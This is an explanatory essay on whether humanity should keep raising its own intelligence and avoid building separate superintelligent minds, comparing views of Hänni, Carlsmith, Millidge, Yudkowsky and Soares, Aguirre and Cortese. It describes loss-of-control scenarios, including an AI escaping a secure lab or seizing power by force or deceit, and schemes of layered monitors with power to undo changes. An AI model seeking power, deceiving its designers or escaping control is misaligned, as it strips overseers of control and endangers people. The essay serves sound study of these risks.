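# Whether humanity should keep increasing its own intelligence and avoid creating top thinkers not descended from humans

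## The proposal and the distinctions it needs

Some writers on the future of intelligence hold that humanity should keep making itself smarter indefinitely and should not create thinkers of some other origin that come to surpass it. This view is part of two debates. The debate over human enhancement is about whether to raise human mental abilities through genetics, drugs, devices or education. The second debate is about whether anyone should build machines more intelligent than humans, and on what terms.

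Call the combined view the proposal. It has two parts:

- Something to pursue: humanity keeps increasing its own intelligence, with no planned stopping point.
- Something to avoid: the creation of top thinkers that do not descend from humans, meaning separate minds that outgrow humanity.

A separate mind here means one that somebody builds as a distinct artefact rather than by modifying or raising a human. The usual example is a neural network that a company trains from scratch. A child whose parents chose among embryos clearly doesn't qualify. Cases such as a computer copy of a person's brain are harder to classify, because people disagree about which link to present humans counts as descent: genes, continuous modification, copying, upbringing or culture. In a footnote in *kh's Shortform* (2026), Kaarel Hänni, a researcher who posts as kh, states both parts of the proposal, writing that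 humans should determine the future "from inside human life" and that no separate system should design their affairs from outside.

The fear behind the second part is about as old as computers. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and his colleague I. J. Good agreed, as Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* recounts. In 1965 Good explained how this might happen. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one still. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered whether enhanced people might take that role instead. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, he argued that a surge of genetically enhanced humans would be harder to make safe than AI. Hänni answered him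 with a list of points in favour of the human route, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*.

### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to find ways of solving problems across many subjects, and to find better ways when the old ones fail. It comes in degrees, and this definition allows for more of it than the cleverest person so far has had.

The EA Forum's *Superintelligence* entry defines a superintelligence as a system whose intellectual performance vastly exceeds that of any human in all relevant domains. It might think better thoughts than people do, think similar thoughts much faster, or consist of many minds that together outperform any person. It could be a machine or a living being, since genetic engineering could in principle produce one. The proposal therefore allows superintelligence but restricts where it comes from, since a humanity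 that kept growing smarter for long enough would become superintelligent itself.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, adds that superintelligence is a threshold that an AI could greatly exceed. An AI qualifies if it is far better than any expert at basically every task where that is possible (he excludes tic-tac-toe), and much stronger ones might follow. So even a superintelligent humanity could ask whether to build something separate and smarter.

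Alignment means making a more capable mind such that its creation and its later growth go well by the lights of those who made it. For AI, Carlsmith sets out the problem as a tension between two goals. People want the benefits that superintelligent AI could bring, such as cures for diseases. They also want to avoid a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against their designers' intentions end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead. Going for the benefits can bring on the loss of control. He counts three ways of not failing:

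- People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent AI agents.
- They handle it if they build such agents without losing control, but cannot safely draw on the agents' main abilities.
- They solve it if they can safely draw on those abilities and so get the benefits.

The second part of the proposal is avoidance in this sense. Carlsmith points out that it need not mean giving up the benefits, because enhanced humans or less powerful AIs might deliver most of them, though perhaps more slowly or at a higher price.

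The term "alignment" applies to people too. Millidge argues that a handover to a generation of engineered geniuses would go well only if they cared about everyone else's welfare, or about goodness more generally. Choosing to enhance humans does not by itself settle whether they would.

Human enhancement is any deliberate increase in the mental abilities of humans or their descendants. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on it and writes as tsvibt, calls it human intelligence amplification in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Hänni's examples are at the modest end and include a course in linear algebra and a gene therapy that changes one variant. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the EA Forum, lists examples at the other end, including brain implants, brains engineered to be larger, and software that coarsely imitates a human brain. The software is a borderline case. Someone strict about descent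 would call it a separate mind, because a coarse imitation of brains in general doesn't continue any particular person's life.

### Why top thinkers

The proposal focuses on top thinkers because they are likely to shape what happens next. According to the EA Forum entry, intelligence let humans build a civilisation and become the dominant species, so the arrival of much smarter agents would arguably be the most significant event in human history. New top thinkers would make most of the inventions, including the next generation of minds.

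This can happen without a conquest. Millidge describes how a society that gets its science and economic growth from a new group of enhanced humans soon depends on that group's decisions, regardless of who is legally in charge. Carlsmith describes a spectrum of similar scenarios for AI. At one end, a system escapes from a secure laboratory and takes all its power by force or deceit. At the other, people put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies before the trouble starts.

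"Likely" is the right word for the claim that the best thinkers will decide the most. The cleverest people don't run the world today. Money, office, numbers and force matter a lot, and a brilliant mathematician without a budget has rather little influence. The claim gets stronger as the gap in ability widens, and stronger still if the better thinkers are numerous or fast.

### Holding one part without the other

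The two parts of the proposal are logically independent. Writers in this debate fall into all four combinations of accepting or rejecting each part, though some fit only loosely.

Hänni thinks that governments should ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people in all areas) and that humanity should keep improving itself by biological, cultural and educational means.

A person can also favour smarter humans and have no lasting objection to smarter machines. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists enhanced human labour, along with global AI pauses, among the intermediate steps that could make it feasible to align advanced AI. He does not argue that enhancement should continue indefinitely, so his position matches this combination closely but not exactly.

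The reverse position is restraint about machines with no programme for improving people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, comes close to it in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He wants people not to build uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, and to build other forms of AI instead, along with institutions to manage them. Someone who held the position more strictly would also want to leave human nature alone, because they think the human condition is good enough as it is.

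Millidge comes closest to accepting neither part of the proposal. He thinks aligning AI is the more tractable of the two problems and expects the biological route to arrive late, if at all. But he compares the two routes in his essay and does not flatly reject enhancement.

| | Avoid separate minds that outgrow humanity | No lasting objection to such minds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep raising human intelligence | Hänni | Carlsmith, roughly: enhancement as a step towards safe AI |
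| No commitment to endless enhancement | Aguirre, roughly: tools and institutions in place of AGI | Millidge, roughly: AI as the more tractable route |

### Descent for itself, or as a safeguard

People who want the top thinkers to descend from humans may value human descent for itself, as someone might value the survival of a family or a language. Or they may treat it as a safeguard for other things, such as kindness, freedom or the survival of people now alive, because they think minds that come from us are more likely to protect what we care about.

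In his list of positives, Hänni values human descent both as a safeguard and for its own sake. He argues that similar minds tend to have similar values, so a somewhat modified humanity would probably keep fairly good ones. He also holds that humans and humanity are "just cool", and he tests this view on a case in which enhanced humans found their own state under a dome and make the rest of the planet uninhabitable, killing everyone else. He calls this very bad but still thinks it important that the future would be a human one. Someone who valued descent only as a safeguard could take no comfort in that, because the safeguard would have failed completely.

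Other writers rely on the safeguard. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see no major alignment problem with augmented humans, who would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. *Biological superintelligence* goes further and claims that the biological route avoids the alignment problem entirely. That claim is too strong as it stands, since people with ordinary human brains have run death camps. Millidge adds that clever humans can scheme and betray, that power tends to corrupt them, and that nobody can inspect, edit or roll back a human mind the way engineers can with an AI.

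People may want top thinkers to be descended from humans as a safeguard, or because they value descent for itself. A thought experiment separates these reasons. Suppose everyone had excellent grounds to trust the values of a mind not descended from humans, better grounds than they have for trusting their own grandchildren. Anyone who wants descent only as a safeguard should then drop the objection, but those who value it for itself will still feel that something is missing and need to explain what.

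### For a while, or for ever

Restraint about creating separate minds can be temporary or permanent, and writers are often vague about which they mean. Aguirre wants humanity to avoid supplanting itself with machines "at least for a while". Hänni wants restraint for at least the next hundred years, and perhaps for ever. Carlsmith sees a pause as a stage on the way to something else.

A temporary restraint needs an end condition, either a date or an achievement such as a reliable method of alignment. If enhanced humans are supposed to produce that achievement, a moratorium of five or ten years would be too short. Millidge estimates that it would take 15 to 30 years before anyone could deploy the reproductive technologies at scale, then at least 20 more for the children to grow up. Allowing some further time for the new adults to solve the problem, he puts the total at roughly 40 to 50 years.

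A permanent restraint needs a reason that always applies. Valuing human descent for itself is such a reason. If the restraint is instead a safeguard, it seems less likely to last, since better knowledge of how to build trustworthy minds could make it unnecessary. It would stay justified only if each new level of intelligence brought new dangers that kept self-improvement the better bet. Hänni argues that new challenges will keep arising, because no method worked out in advance could cover every new way of thinking, and he finds it plausible that self-improvement will always remain the better choice.

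### Every AI, or only the best thinkers

The proposed restraint concerns only minds that would be the best thinkers alive, so it is much narrower than opposition to all AI. It does not rule out a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, however far it outperforms biochemists at that task, because such a system would not be a top thinker.

People who accept narrow tools still disagree about which AIs to rule out. Carlsmith's avoidance excludes only superintelligent AI agents, which leaves room for AIs that do not act on their own, agents with very uneven abilities, and fast agents that are only somewhat better than people. Aguirre would stop earlier, at AGI. Hänni, the strictest of the three, would bar any AI more generally capable than an individual human, for a long time and maybe forever. He would exempt systems that are themselves smarter versions of individual humans.

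"Smarter than humanity" is a much higher threshold than "smarter than a person". One argument for the lower threshold is that a million copies of a system slightly better than one good scientist might together out-think every research institute on Earth, even though no single copy would count as superintelligent. An advantage of the higher threshold is that it rises as people improve, so an AI that would far surpass humanity today might be an ordinary tool for a much smarter humanity later. Both thresholds are hard to apply because, as Carlsmith expects, AIs well short of full superintelligence will probably be strongly superhuman in several important fields.

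### Two families of objection

Critics raise two kinds of objection to the proposal. Some say the preference for human descent is arbitrary. If a separate mind were as wise, as kind and as capable of happiness as any human, it is hard to see why its origin should count against it. Larry Page is said to have accused Elon Musk of speciesism (favouring a being merely because of its species) on this ground. Other critics hold that AIs would be our descendants in every way that matters, or that better minds ought to succeed us whether or not they are our descendants.

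Millidge makes a related criticism, but of the safeguard. He thinks the morals people most want to pass on are mainly cultural and linguistic, so they do not require a human brain. If he is right, human descent is a poor proxy for good values and the wrong criterion for deciding which top thinkers to create.

The other kind of objection is that nobody could sustain the restraint. Separate minds would bring wealth and military power to whoever built them first, so a country or company that held back would lose out to one that did not. The strongest form of this objection is technological determinism, the view that what can be built will be built, whatever anyone prefers. The researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, attributes an extreme version to the AI company Mechanize and rejects it. He grants that humanity is not currently a well-coordinated agent, but he sees it becoming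 more deliberate and argues that a civilisation acting on purpose could choose which technologies to develop.

Benson-Tilsen raises a version of the worry in which the proposal undermines itself. Some of the extra geniuses enhancement produces might work on AGI, which the proposal seeks to avoid creating. He has always thought greater human brainpower is good, but he treats this as a question that needs an answer.

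## Kaarel Hänni's argument that humanity should go on getting smarter itself

Hänni made his longest case for the proposal in *An Advent of Thought*, an essay he posted in March 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. He had meant to write one short note for each day from 1 to 24 December 2024. The essay contains the first eight notes, which are about thinking and alignment. He planned ten more on values and a last six on the proposal itself, but had not published any of these when the essay appeared. The essay therefore gives the premises of his argument, but readers have to gather much of the conclusion from asides and footnotes.

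In 2026, posting as kh, Hänni announced a collection of his notes from 2023 to 2026. Several titles fit the subject of the missing six, such as "we should grow immensely but with great care" and "a human future isn't petty". In another title, he suggests that people "just become smarter" instead of building a very different artificial system, and adds "tentatively indefinitely" in brackets.

The argument goes roughly like this:

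1. Mathematics is an endless task. However much people have proved, more of value remains.
2. If mathematics is endless, then so are working out how to think and inventing useful technology.
3. A mind can therefore always become much better at thinking, and nearly any mind will have reasons to want to.
4. New ways of thinking bring new dangers. Nobody can devise a method in advance that deals with all of them, so handling growth well takes fresh thought at every stage.
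5. It is therefore better for humanity to become smarter itself, with care, than to build a separate mind that is smarter than humanity.

Hänni defends the first four steps at some length. He states the last one and leaves most of its defence to the later notes.

Hänni believes each claim, but he feels uneasy about many of them, expects some to turn out to be meaningless rather than false, and worries that he is wrong about all of it. He adds that, to a significant extent, the claims are right or wrong together. In a footnote, he jokingly suggests that he expects to conclude within a few years that he was confused about something major.

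### What makes a task endless

Hänni calls such a task an infinite endeavour. His working definition is a task in which, after any finite amount of progress, more progress remains than has been made so far. He compares the work to collecting pieces of different masses, where a collector can pick up only finitely many pieces in any finite time. Whether the endeavour is infinite depends on whether the masses add up to a finite total.

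Suppose the discoveries in some field are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but together they are worth only 1. The first *n* discoveries complete 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the task, so ten complete 1023/1024 of it, or 99.9%. Hänni says he does not mean this kind of infinity. Now suppose that each discovery is worth 1. After any finite number of discoveries, whether ten or ten million, the value still to come is infinite.

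In an intermediate case, the discoveries are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, shrinking towards zero, but their total still has no limit. The third and fourth together are worth more than 1/2, and so are the next four, the next eight and so on. Hänni lets people merge small pieces into one larger challenge, so this field counts as endless too. But each group contains twice as many discoveries as the one before. At one discovery a year, the first group takes two years and the twentieth takes about a million, so progress can become extremely slow even on a task that is endless in his sense.

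He more or less allows for this. He finds it plausible that energy use and computing will grow in a burst and then much more slowly for a long era, and doesn't think it far-fetched that intelligence would do something similar.

Whether a task is endless also depends on how one measures value. Mathematics is finite for someone who only wants a proof of one particular theorem. Hänni counts discovering special relativity as a finite problem, and probably finding the fundamental laws of physics too. He thinks physics as a whole is endless, because physicists keep inventing new things to study, such as lasers. His other examples of endless tasks include writing novels, cooking mushroom pies and being funny. He leaves the choice of measure for later, which is a gap in his argument because that choice nearly settles whether a task is endless.

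Hänni also gives an example that poses a problem for his working definition of an infinite endeavour. Someone wakes each morning in a locked room and earns one unit of value by pressing a button. More presses always remain than the person has made, so the task counts as infinite, though it involves almost no novelty. Hänni therefore considers a stricter definition, under which a task is infinite only if nobody can finish either the task or working out how to do it. Button-pressing fails this test because "press it every morning" is a complete method. His later step about alignment needs the stricter definition because he claims there that no complete method exists.

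### From mathematics to thinking and technology

Hänni mostly asserts that mathematics is endless. He appeals to the impression people get when they look at the subject, that far more remains to be understood than anyone has understood, and he asks doubters to imagine looking at it in 1900. He argues more carefully for the links to the other two tasks:

- If mathematics is endless, so is the question of how to do it. Ideas such as the vector space are partly tools for finding proofs, so understanding more mathematics is largely the same thing as getting better at doing it.
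- If the question of how to do mathematics is endless, so is the question of how to think, because mathematicians do not use some special kind of thought.
- If the question of how to think is endless, so is technology, because ways of thinking are themselves inventions. Writing and the statistician's p-value are examples.
- If technology is endless, so is mathematics, because mathematics is one of the technologies people build and it turns up in most of the others.

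The links form a circle, so the three tasks are either all endless or all finite, but this doesn't establish which. Someone who thinks mathematics will one day run out of interesting questions can accept every link and conclude that thinking will run out too.

Hänni can fall back on weaker claims. One is that the task is "practically infinite", meaning that more of it would remain however much progress anyone could make in this universe. An even weaker claim is that a thousand years of human research would not come close to finishing it. I find this last claim hard to dispute, and it is enough to justify the restraint of at least a hundred years that Hänni wants, but not permanent restraint.

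A reader who commented under the essay accepted that there are endless things to learn and endless strategies for learning them, but denied that this makes intelligence itself endless. The reader argued that the human genome builds a finite and understandable learning algorithm into the brain, and that this algorithm finds everything else. Its settings may vary, so one learner might expect C after A and B because it has seen the pattern twice, while another waits for ten repetitions. In the reader's view, many settings work, and finding the best hardly matters. Nobody found the ideal settings for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. If perfect settings had cut its practice from 40 million games to 20 million, that would have saved about twelve hours.

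In the essay, Hänni already gives part of an answer by distinguishing between specifying a thing and understanding it. Someone could know the position of every atom at the time evolution began and still have no idea what evolution would be doing billions of years later. In the same way, engineers can know all the code that produces an AI without understanding the AI.

I think this answer is good enough for Hänni's purposes, because nobody can tell from a short recipe for a learner what the learner will come to want. But it also weakens Hänni's argument, because if a finite recipe can produce a mind that keeps on learning, a separate mind might cope with an endless task as well as humanity could.

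### Why no fixed method would be enough

Hänni distinguishes one big alignment problem from several small ones. The big problem is to make things go well while minds keep getting better at thinking, forever. One small problem is to create a system that is smarter than humanity is now and fine to create. This is easy in a sense, because humanity next year will be such a system, and though it may still destroy itself, it will be no more suicidal than humanity is now. Another small problem is to end the current period of danger from AI, which he thinks people could do by understanding the danger and banning AGI.

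Hänni thinks the big problem is endless, mainly because people can prepare for a new way of thinking only once they can see it clearly enough to study it, and by then somebody is usually already using it or about to. Studying it well also tends to require playing with it. He finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 identifying the internet as something that needed managing and then working out how to manage it. Before Euclid, nobody could have understood the axiomatic method well without inventing it, and Kurt Gödel discovered some of the most important facts about it only two thousand years later. Humans without language could hardly have prepared for language.

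He also pictures understanding as a blob expanding in a space with very many dimensions, though he doesn't intend this as an argument. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains about 14% of its volume in three dimensions, but more than 99% in a hundred. Any given point ends up deep inside the growing blob, so people do get clearer about any given thing. Yet at any time, nearly everything they understand lies close to the edge of their understanding.

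Hänni rejects the idea of a finite master method for all this new thinking, because it would be like a finite protocol for doing all of mathematics. He gives the same answer if the idea is moved up another level. He accepts that some ideas apply widely, such as being extremely careful when becoming smarter. He also admits that his conclusion depends to some extent on a mind's values. A being that only wanted to turn planets into diamond could launch some fairly stupid machines and stop thinking, but he considers such values strange and unlikely. Even if alignment were a finite problem, he expects that people would solve it at about the time they finished mathematics and technology, when they would have nothing left for a smarter system to do.

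Hänni's historical examples show that people rarely foresee new ways of thinking, but not that this is usually disastrous. Nobody was ready for the axiomatic method, and it did no harm. People built the internet first and dealt with many of its problems afterwards. To show that being unable to prepare is very dangerous, Hänni also needs the premise that some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them. That premise is plausible for a mind much more capable than everyone else, but it is a reason for small steps regardless of who takes them.

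### Does endlessness rule out a separate mind?

Even if growth needs new thinking at every stage, that thinking could come from a separate mind. Hänni concedes in a footnote that someone could accept everything in his eight notes and still hope that AIs will do alignment research forever and handle each new challenge as it comes. He expects such futures to consist overwhelmingly of AIs doing AI things, with almost nothing meaningfully human going on, but he admits that the notes so far do not justify this expectation.

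Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* gives a reason to think that an AI could manage its own growth. An AI deciding whether to build a successor has to estimate how well its goals would be achieved if the successor existed, which is an ordinary question of fact. If it estimates such things as well as people do, it won't predictably overestimate or underestimate the answer, so it will give the successor's existence the right weight in its decision.

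This only partly settles the matter, because the AI would judge its successor by its own goals. If those goals are slightly wrong from our point of view, an AI with sound judgement will tend to preserve the error. The argument therefore shifts from the endlessness of growth to whether anyone can build the first separate mind well enough to trust it with everything that follows.

What endlessness does rule out is narrower. Nobody can write a textbook on becoming smarter, build a mind that follows it, and rely on the textbook from then on. Hänni tests the limits by asking what a text of 100,000 words could achieve:

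- Some text could probably get humanity out of its present danger, either by persuading people to take more care or by explaining how to make uploads. He thinks people could realistically write one.
- Some text would let people build a good alien mind smarter than they are, at least if the mind only had to write another book and then destroy itself. He admits that this rather dodges the question.
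- Some source code would probably produce a mind that spends a century destroying any AGI that anyone builds, does nothing else, and then destroys itself.
- A textbook that let people understand how to build such a mind for themselves seems much harder. He guesses that one is possible, and is very unsure whether humanity will ever be in a position to write it.
- A guardian that stays ahead of a growing humanity indefinitely is harder again. He thinks building one will probably never be a good idea.

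Hänni's doubts about a separate mind grow as it gets a longer job and more room to change. A machine with one task and an end date might work from a finished plan, but a permanent guardian could not. So he doesn't reject every separate mind on principle. He says it might be fine to create a highly non-human system that is slightly smarter than people overall and wants to be friends with humans and become smarter together with them. He considers this very unlikely on the present course. In a later exchange, kh similarly says that people should not rule out deep friendships with aliens but should approach them with great caution.

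### Why changing oneself might be safer

The main advantage of changing oneself is that one starts from an existing human. Hänni argues that slightly modified humans would probably keep fairly good values. Someone who designs a mind from scratch has to get everything right at once, with a limited understanding of minds. Hänni grants that an AI would share a meaningful amount of human culture, but he thinks that changing the learning algorithms and the whole setting in which a mind learns amounts to creating "some totally new guy".

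The essay compares four ways of becoming more capable: doing algebraic geometry, inventing probability theory, connecting artificial neurons to a brain and training them to help with mathematics, and making an AI hoping it will do the mathematics. Hänni expects that some would be much safer than others, even if each were scaled to give the same gain in ability, and that people could partly tell in advance which ones.

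People also have some experience with the milder methods, such as taking stimulants, meditating and practising reasoning techniques. These have seldom led to catastrophe, but none has made anyone vastly smarter.

*The AI AI safety problem* (2020), an essay on Millidge's website, challenges the idea that changing oneself is safer. It considers an AI that could enhance itself. This AI faces the same dilemma as its designers, because it has to be sure that its smarter self will still act on its present goals. The smarter self will then face the same problem with an even smarter one. According to the essay, the AI should enhance itself only if it is sure that every problem in the series can be solved. The same reasoning applies equally to a person who could enhance themselves.

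As long as no single step is certain to fail, endless growth has some chance of going well for ever only if the risks of all the steps add up to a finite total. If each enhancement carries an independent 1% risk of ruin, the chance of getting through a hundred enhancements is 37%, and the chance of getting through a thousand is about 1 in 23,000. The chance approaches zero as the enhancements continue, and a smaller constant risk only slows the decline. If the first risk is 1% and each later risk is half the one before, the chance of never coming to ruin is about 98%. People would therefore want to keep the total risk finite while the value of their discoveries grows without limit.

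Hänni needs some way of making the risks shrink as people get smarter, though he says he isn't talking about provable safety. Greater intelligence might help with that, but it might also make the available changes more drastic. He is very unsure how long a stretch of growth anyone could reasonably expect to go well.

### Ideas for improving oneself safely

Hänni collected his practical suggestions in a note called "some ideas for safe self-improvement", which he shared under the name Kaarel. He doubts that there is a formula for becoming more capable while keeping one's character. His suggestions are meant as the beginning of a guidebook that its users would keep rewriting:

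- Think about whether each change is a good idea, and about how to do that thinking.
- Keep most of the existing structure, and add or replace small parts one by one. He calls making a new mind from scratch an extremely "scary/stupid" way to improve oneself.
- Leave an earlier version behind to examine the new one, with the power to undo the change.
- Stay honest with whoever is doing the examining.
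- Have monitors at several levels. A very old version might advise a more recent one, which can still reverse what comes next.
- Perhaps hold votes among versions.
- Let some version edit these arrangements, since otherwise they will decay into a broken formality.

Hänni also looks for guidance in human life. In his view, an upload that plans to copy itself and share power with the copies should first study what goes wrong in democracies and how a society differs from a person. A couple who stay in love while both change are a possible model for staying committed through growth. The model is imperfect because a couple grow together, while a mind that had outgrown everyone would have to keep caring about people too limited to be its intellectual partners. Hänni also considers religious belief in reward and punishment after death. People have done great science while holding such beliefs, but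 a mind relying on them would have to keep believing what he regards as a falsehood even as it learned an enormous amount.

In the comment that introduces the note, Kaarel discusses what sort of person one might select to grow far beyond everyone else. He would look for honesty and a record of keeping promises even when doing so was against the person's interests and they expected no reward. He trusts general kindness less because it could turn into some kind of utilitarianism, the family of views on which people should maximise total welfare. Under nearly every version, it would be good to use the atoms of existing people for something better. A commitment to help particular people is harder to reinterpret in that way.

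The power to reverse a change is the most attractive of these ideas, but it is useful only if an earlier version can recognise that a smarter one has gone wrong, which gets harder as the gap between them widens. A chain of monitors helps because each version judges one only a little ahead of it. The change also has to be reversible. Engineers could restore an upload from a saved copy, though deleting the newer version might amount to killing someone. Nobody can roll back a biological human, as Millidge points out, so the note fits uploads better than genetic enhancement.

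Small steps also don't limit how much a mind eventually changes. Benson-Tilsen has argued that a highly capable mind goes through deep changes, and that nothing in it lasts unless something actively preserves it. Hänni expects good futures to involve radical change, so he can't rely on small steps to preserve what matters.

A population might offer protection that a single mind lacks. One reader of kh's reply to Millidge thought it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, since the others could deal with them. The reader thought AIs were different because they are so easy to change and copy that one careless project could spoil things for everyone. This favours many people growing at a similar pace, but it doesn't make it any safer for one person to race ahead.

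Hänni lists three possible users of the guidebook: an AI of about human intelligence that cares about humanity and improves itself, an upload, and humanity as a whole. He thinks the AI plan is crazy and that nobody should try it. But if the same precautions would help all three, they can't be what makes the human route safer, so the case for that route has to rest on its starting point.

### Whether this counts as never building superintelligence

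Hänni put the idea to Carlsmith in a comment on one of his essays. Carlsmith had given two options for what to do if people can't build AIs they trust to do alignment research: never build superintelligence, or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating their brains. Hänni replied that this left out the possibility of humans continuing to become more intelligent, carefully and deliberately, maybe forever.

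Carlsmith answered that he had used "superintelligence" to mean superintelligent AI. If the people in Hänni's scenario never built that, he would say they had never built superintelligence. He also repeated that avoiding superintelligence need not mean giving up the benefits.

Hänni still found the framing unnatural. The people he has in mind would become more and more artificial, in the sense that minds would have designed more and more of what they are made of. Eventually they would be much more capable than anything anyone might create by 2100. It sounds odd to say that such people never built superintelligence, since they would have made themselves superintelligent.

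Carlsmith and Hänni hardly disagree about what would happen, but they classify futures differently. Carlsmith asks whether people build a superintelligent AI, and on that basis he is right to put Hänni's path under avoidance. Hänni asks whether the smartest minds grew out of humanity. These tests give the same answer while enhancement means better education or a few changed genes, but they diverge once most of a person's mind is designed hardware and software. "No superintelligent AI" is then a clear rule only if someone specifies how much of a person may be artificial, and to apply Hänni's test, someone must explain what makes a changed humanity the same humanity. Hänni admits that it is unclear what continuing to become smarter means and that people would have to keep working it out as they went.

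### The argument from self-determination

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objects to creating a separate mind even if it turns out well, whereas the arguments so far have mostly been that it might turn out badly. He criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people were smarter and more inclined to agree. Cortese thinks building such an AI would be wrong even if it could be built and stayed reliably friendly however much it improved itself, because it would decide humanity's fate on humanity's behalf. He sees the wish to determine one's own life as the core of being human, and finds that wish in the long history of respect for liberty, rights and democracy.

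Hänni's argument, as he states it, is too broad. He objects to any intelligent agent that decides humanity's fate "at whatever scale and in whatever context", yet parents, courts and elected governments make decisions that shape other people's lives. Most people accept this where they had a say in the arrangement and can change it. By the same standard, a society that voted to take an AI's advice, and could stop taking it, would still be governing itself. His objection is strongest against an authority that people can't dismiss.

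If alignment is an endless problem, as Hänni argues, an AI guardian could never finish the work, give people the answer and switch itself off, as it could with a finite problem. People who gave it the job would permanently hand over control of the direction of human growth, and they would understand less and less of what they had handed over.

The argument does not favour human descent as such, because a small group of enhanced people who decided everything for everyone else would violate self-determination just as an AI would. Cortese recognises this and proposes keeping all interacting minds roughly equal, so that people become superintelligent only compared with their past selves. His plan still includes a self-improving AI, which would pause after each step, test whether humans had kept up, and find a way to raise their intelligence to its own level before taking the next step. This would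 keep a separate mind from outgrowing humanity, but it would still create top thinkers not descended from humans, so it meets only part of the proposal.

The plan also conflicts with another of his principles. He thinks it is wrong to bind a self-modifying AI to fixed values, since the AI has a claim to self-determination too. But his plan works only if the AI keeps treating human enhancement as a necessary part of its own improvement through every round of changes. An AI free to form its own values might drop that requirement.

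Humans and an AI would find it hard to improve at the same pace, even if the AI were willing. Cortese explains that software can change itself by rewriting files, while humans need a physical way to alter their brains, and too large or sudden a change might break the continuity between a person's past and future self. The AI would therefore have to wait for humans to catch up. If the enhancement were genetic, each round could take a generation, and a rival AI that didn't wait could get far ahead during the first round.

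## Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen: smarter humans as a way to survive AI

Hänni wants humanity to go on getting smarter, with no end in view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want some people to get much smarter so that they can do a particular job. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and both expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with anything like present methods. Their programme goes roughly like this:

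- Governments stop the development of superintelligent AI.
- Biotechnology makes some researchers smarter than any scientist so far.
- Those researchers spend years or decades on the alignment problem.
- People then build a superintelligent AI that they have good grounds to trust.

Benson-Tilsen has written at length about how the second of these steps might help and how it might backfire.

### Why the halt has to come first

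*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the agreement that MIRI's governance team would like governments to sign. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. The members would not trust one another, so much of the agreement is about verification. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

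Enhancement could not replace this halt. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares answer no and compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses racing against the Model T. Engineers could in principle build a horse as fast as a car, but they would have the car first. Brain implants don't change this. A screen already gets information into the brain quite well, so a useful implant would have to write skills and beliefs directly into the brain, in a format nobody can yet read. An AI could also do anything a person with an implant did, thousands of times faster.

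Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers mainly for their judgement. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they say that alchemists believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do it should feel different from thinking one knows, but the alchemists weren't good enough to notice. They survived their mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not survive a similar one about superintelligence. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very slight clues, as evidence that a person can do better. They hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would catch themselves rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They think handing the problem to an AI would not help, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.

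Readers raised several doubts in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion of an interview with Yudkowsky. One asked how a person with an IQ of 200 could control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. Another replied that the person would only have to design a machine whose motives made control unnecessary. That reply describes the plan correctly, but the designer would still have to foresee how a far more capable mind would behave. Other readers thought enhancement might be unnecessary. If the problem is overconfidence, an institution devoted to being certain before it acts might be a cheaper solution. Alignment is also a young field with a small budget, so perhaps it only needs time and money.

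The history of alchemy gives these readers some support, since people with ordinary brains eventually turned it into chemistry. But this took centuries of failed experiments, and the case for enhancement is strongest if alignment must be solved without such failures.

### Whether they expect superintelligent AI in the end

Yudkowsky and his co-author want humanity to build superhuman AI eventually, but not soon. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes for both of them that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". He is discussing the benefits of AI, so he doesn't just mean enhanced people. The two say elsewhere that enhanced researchers should work out how to build artificial superintelligences that are "truly aligned and stable". Mindplex's review of their book, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything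 will be fine*, quotes a footnote in which they hope that life from Earth, including superhuman AIs, will eventually fill the stars.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore support holding off on top thinkers not descended from humans only until somebody knows how to build a trustworthy one. Like Carlsmith, they treat human enhancement as a step towards safe AI. They think modest enhancement is good in its own right, but their programme includes only as much enhancement as alignment requires. They are also willing to drop it. They call it one promising option among several, are very unsure it would work, and invite people who dislike it to join them in stopping AI development anyway.

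### Good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones

In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, gave his reasons for expecting that raising human intelligence would decrease the risk that AGI kills everyone. His sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason he could think of for expecting it to increase the risk. He doesn't believe all of them, but a few make him hesitate. The enhancement he has in mind would add 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius.

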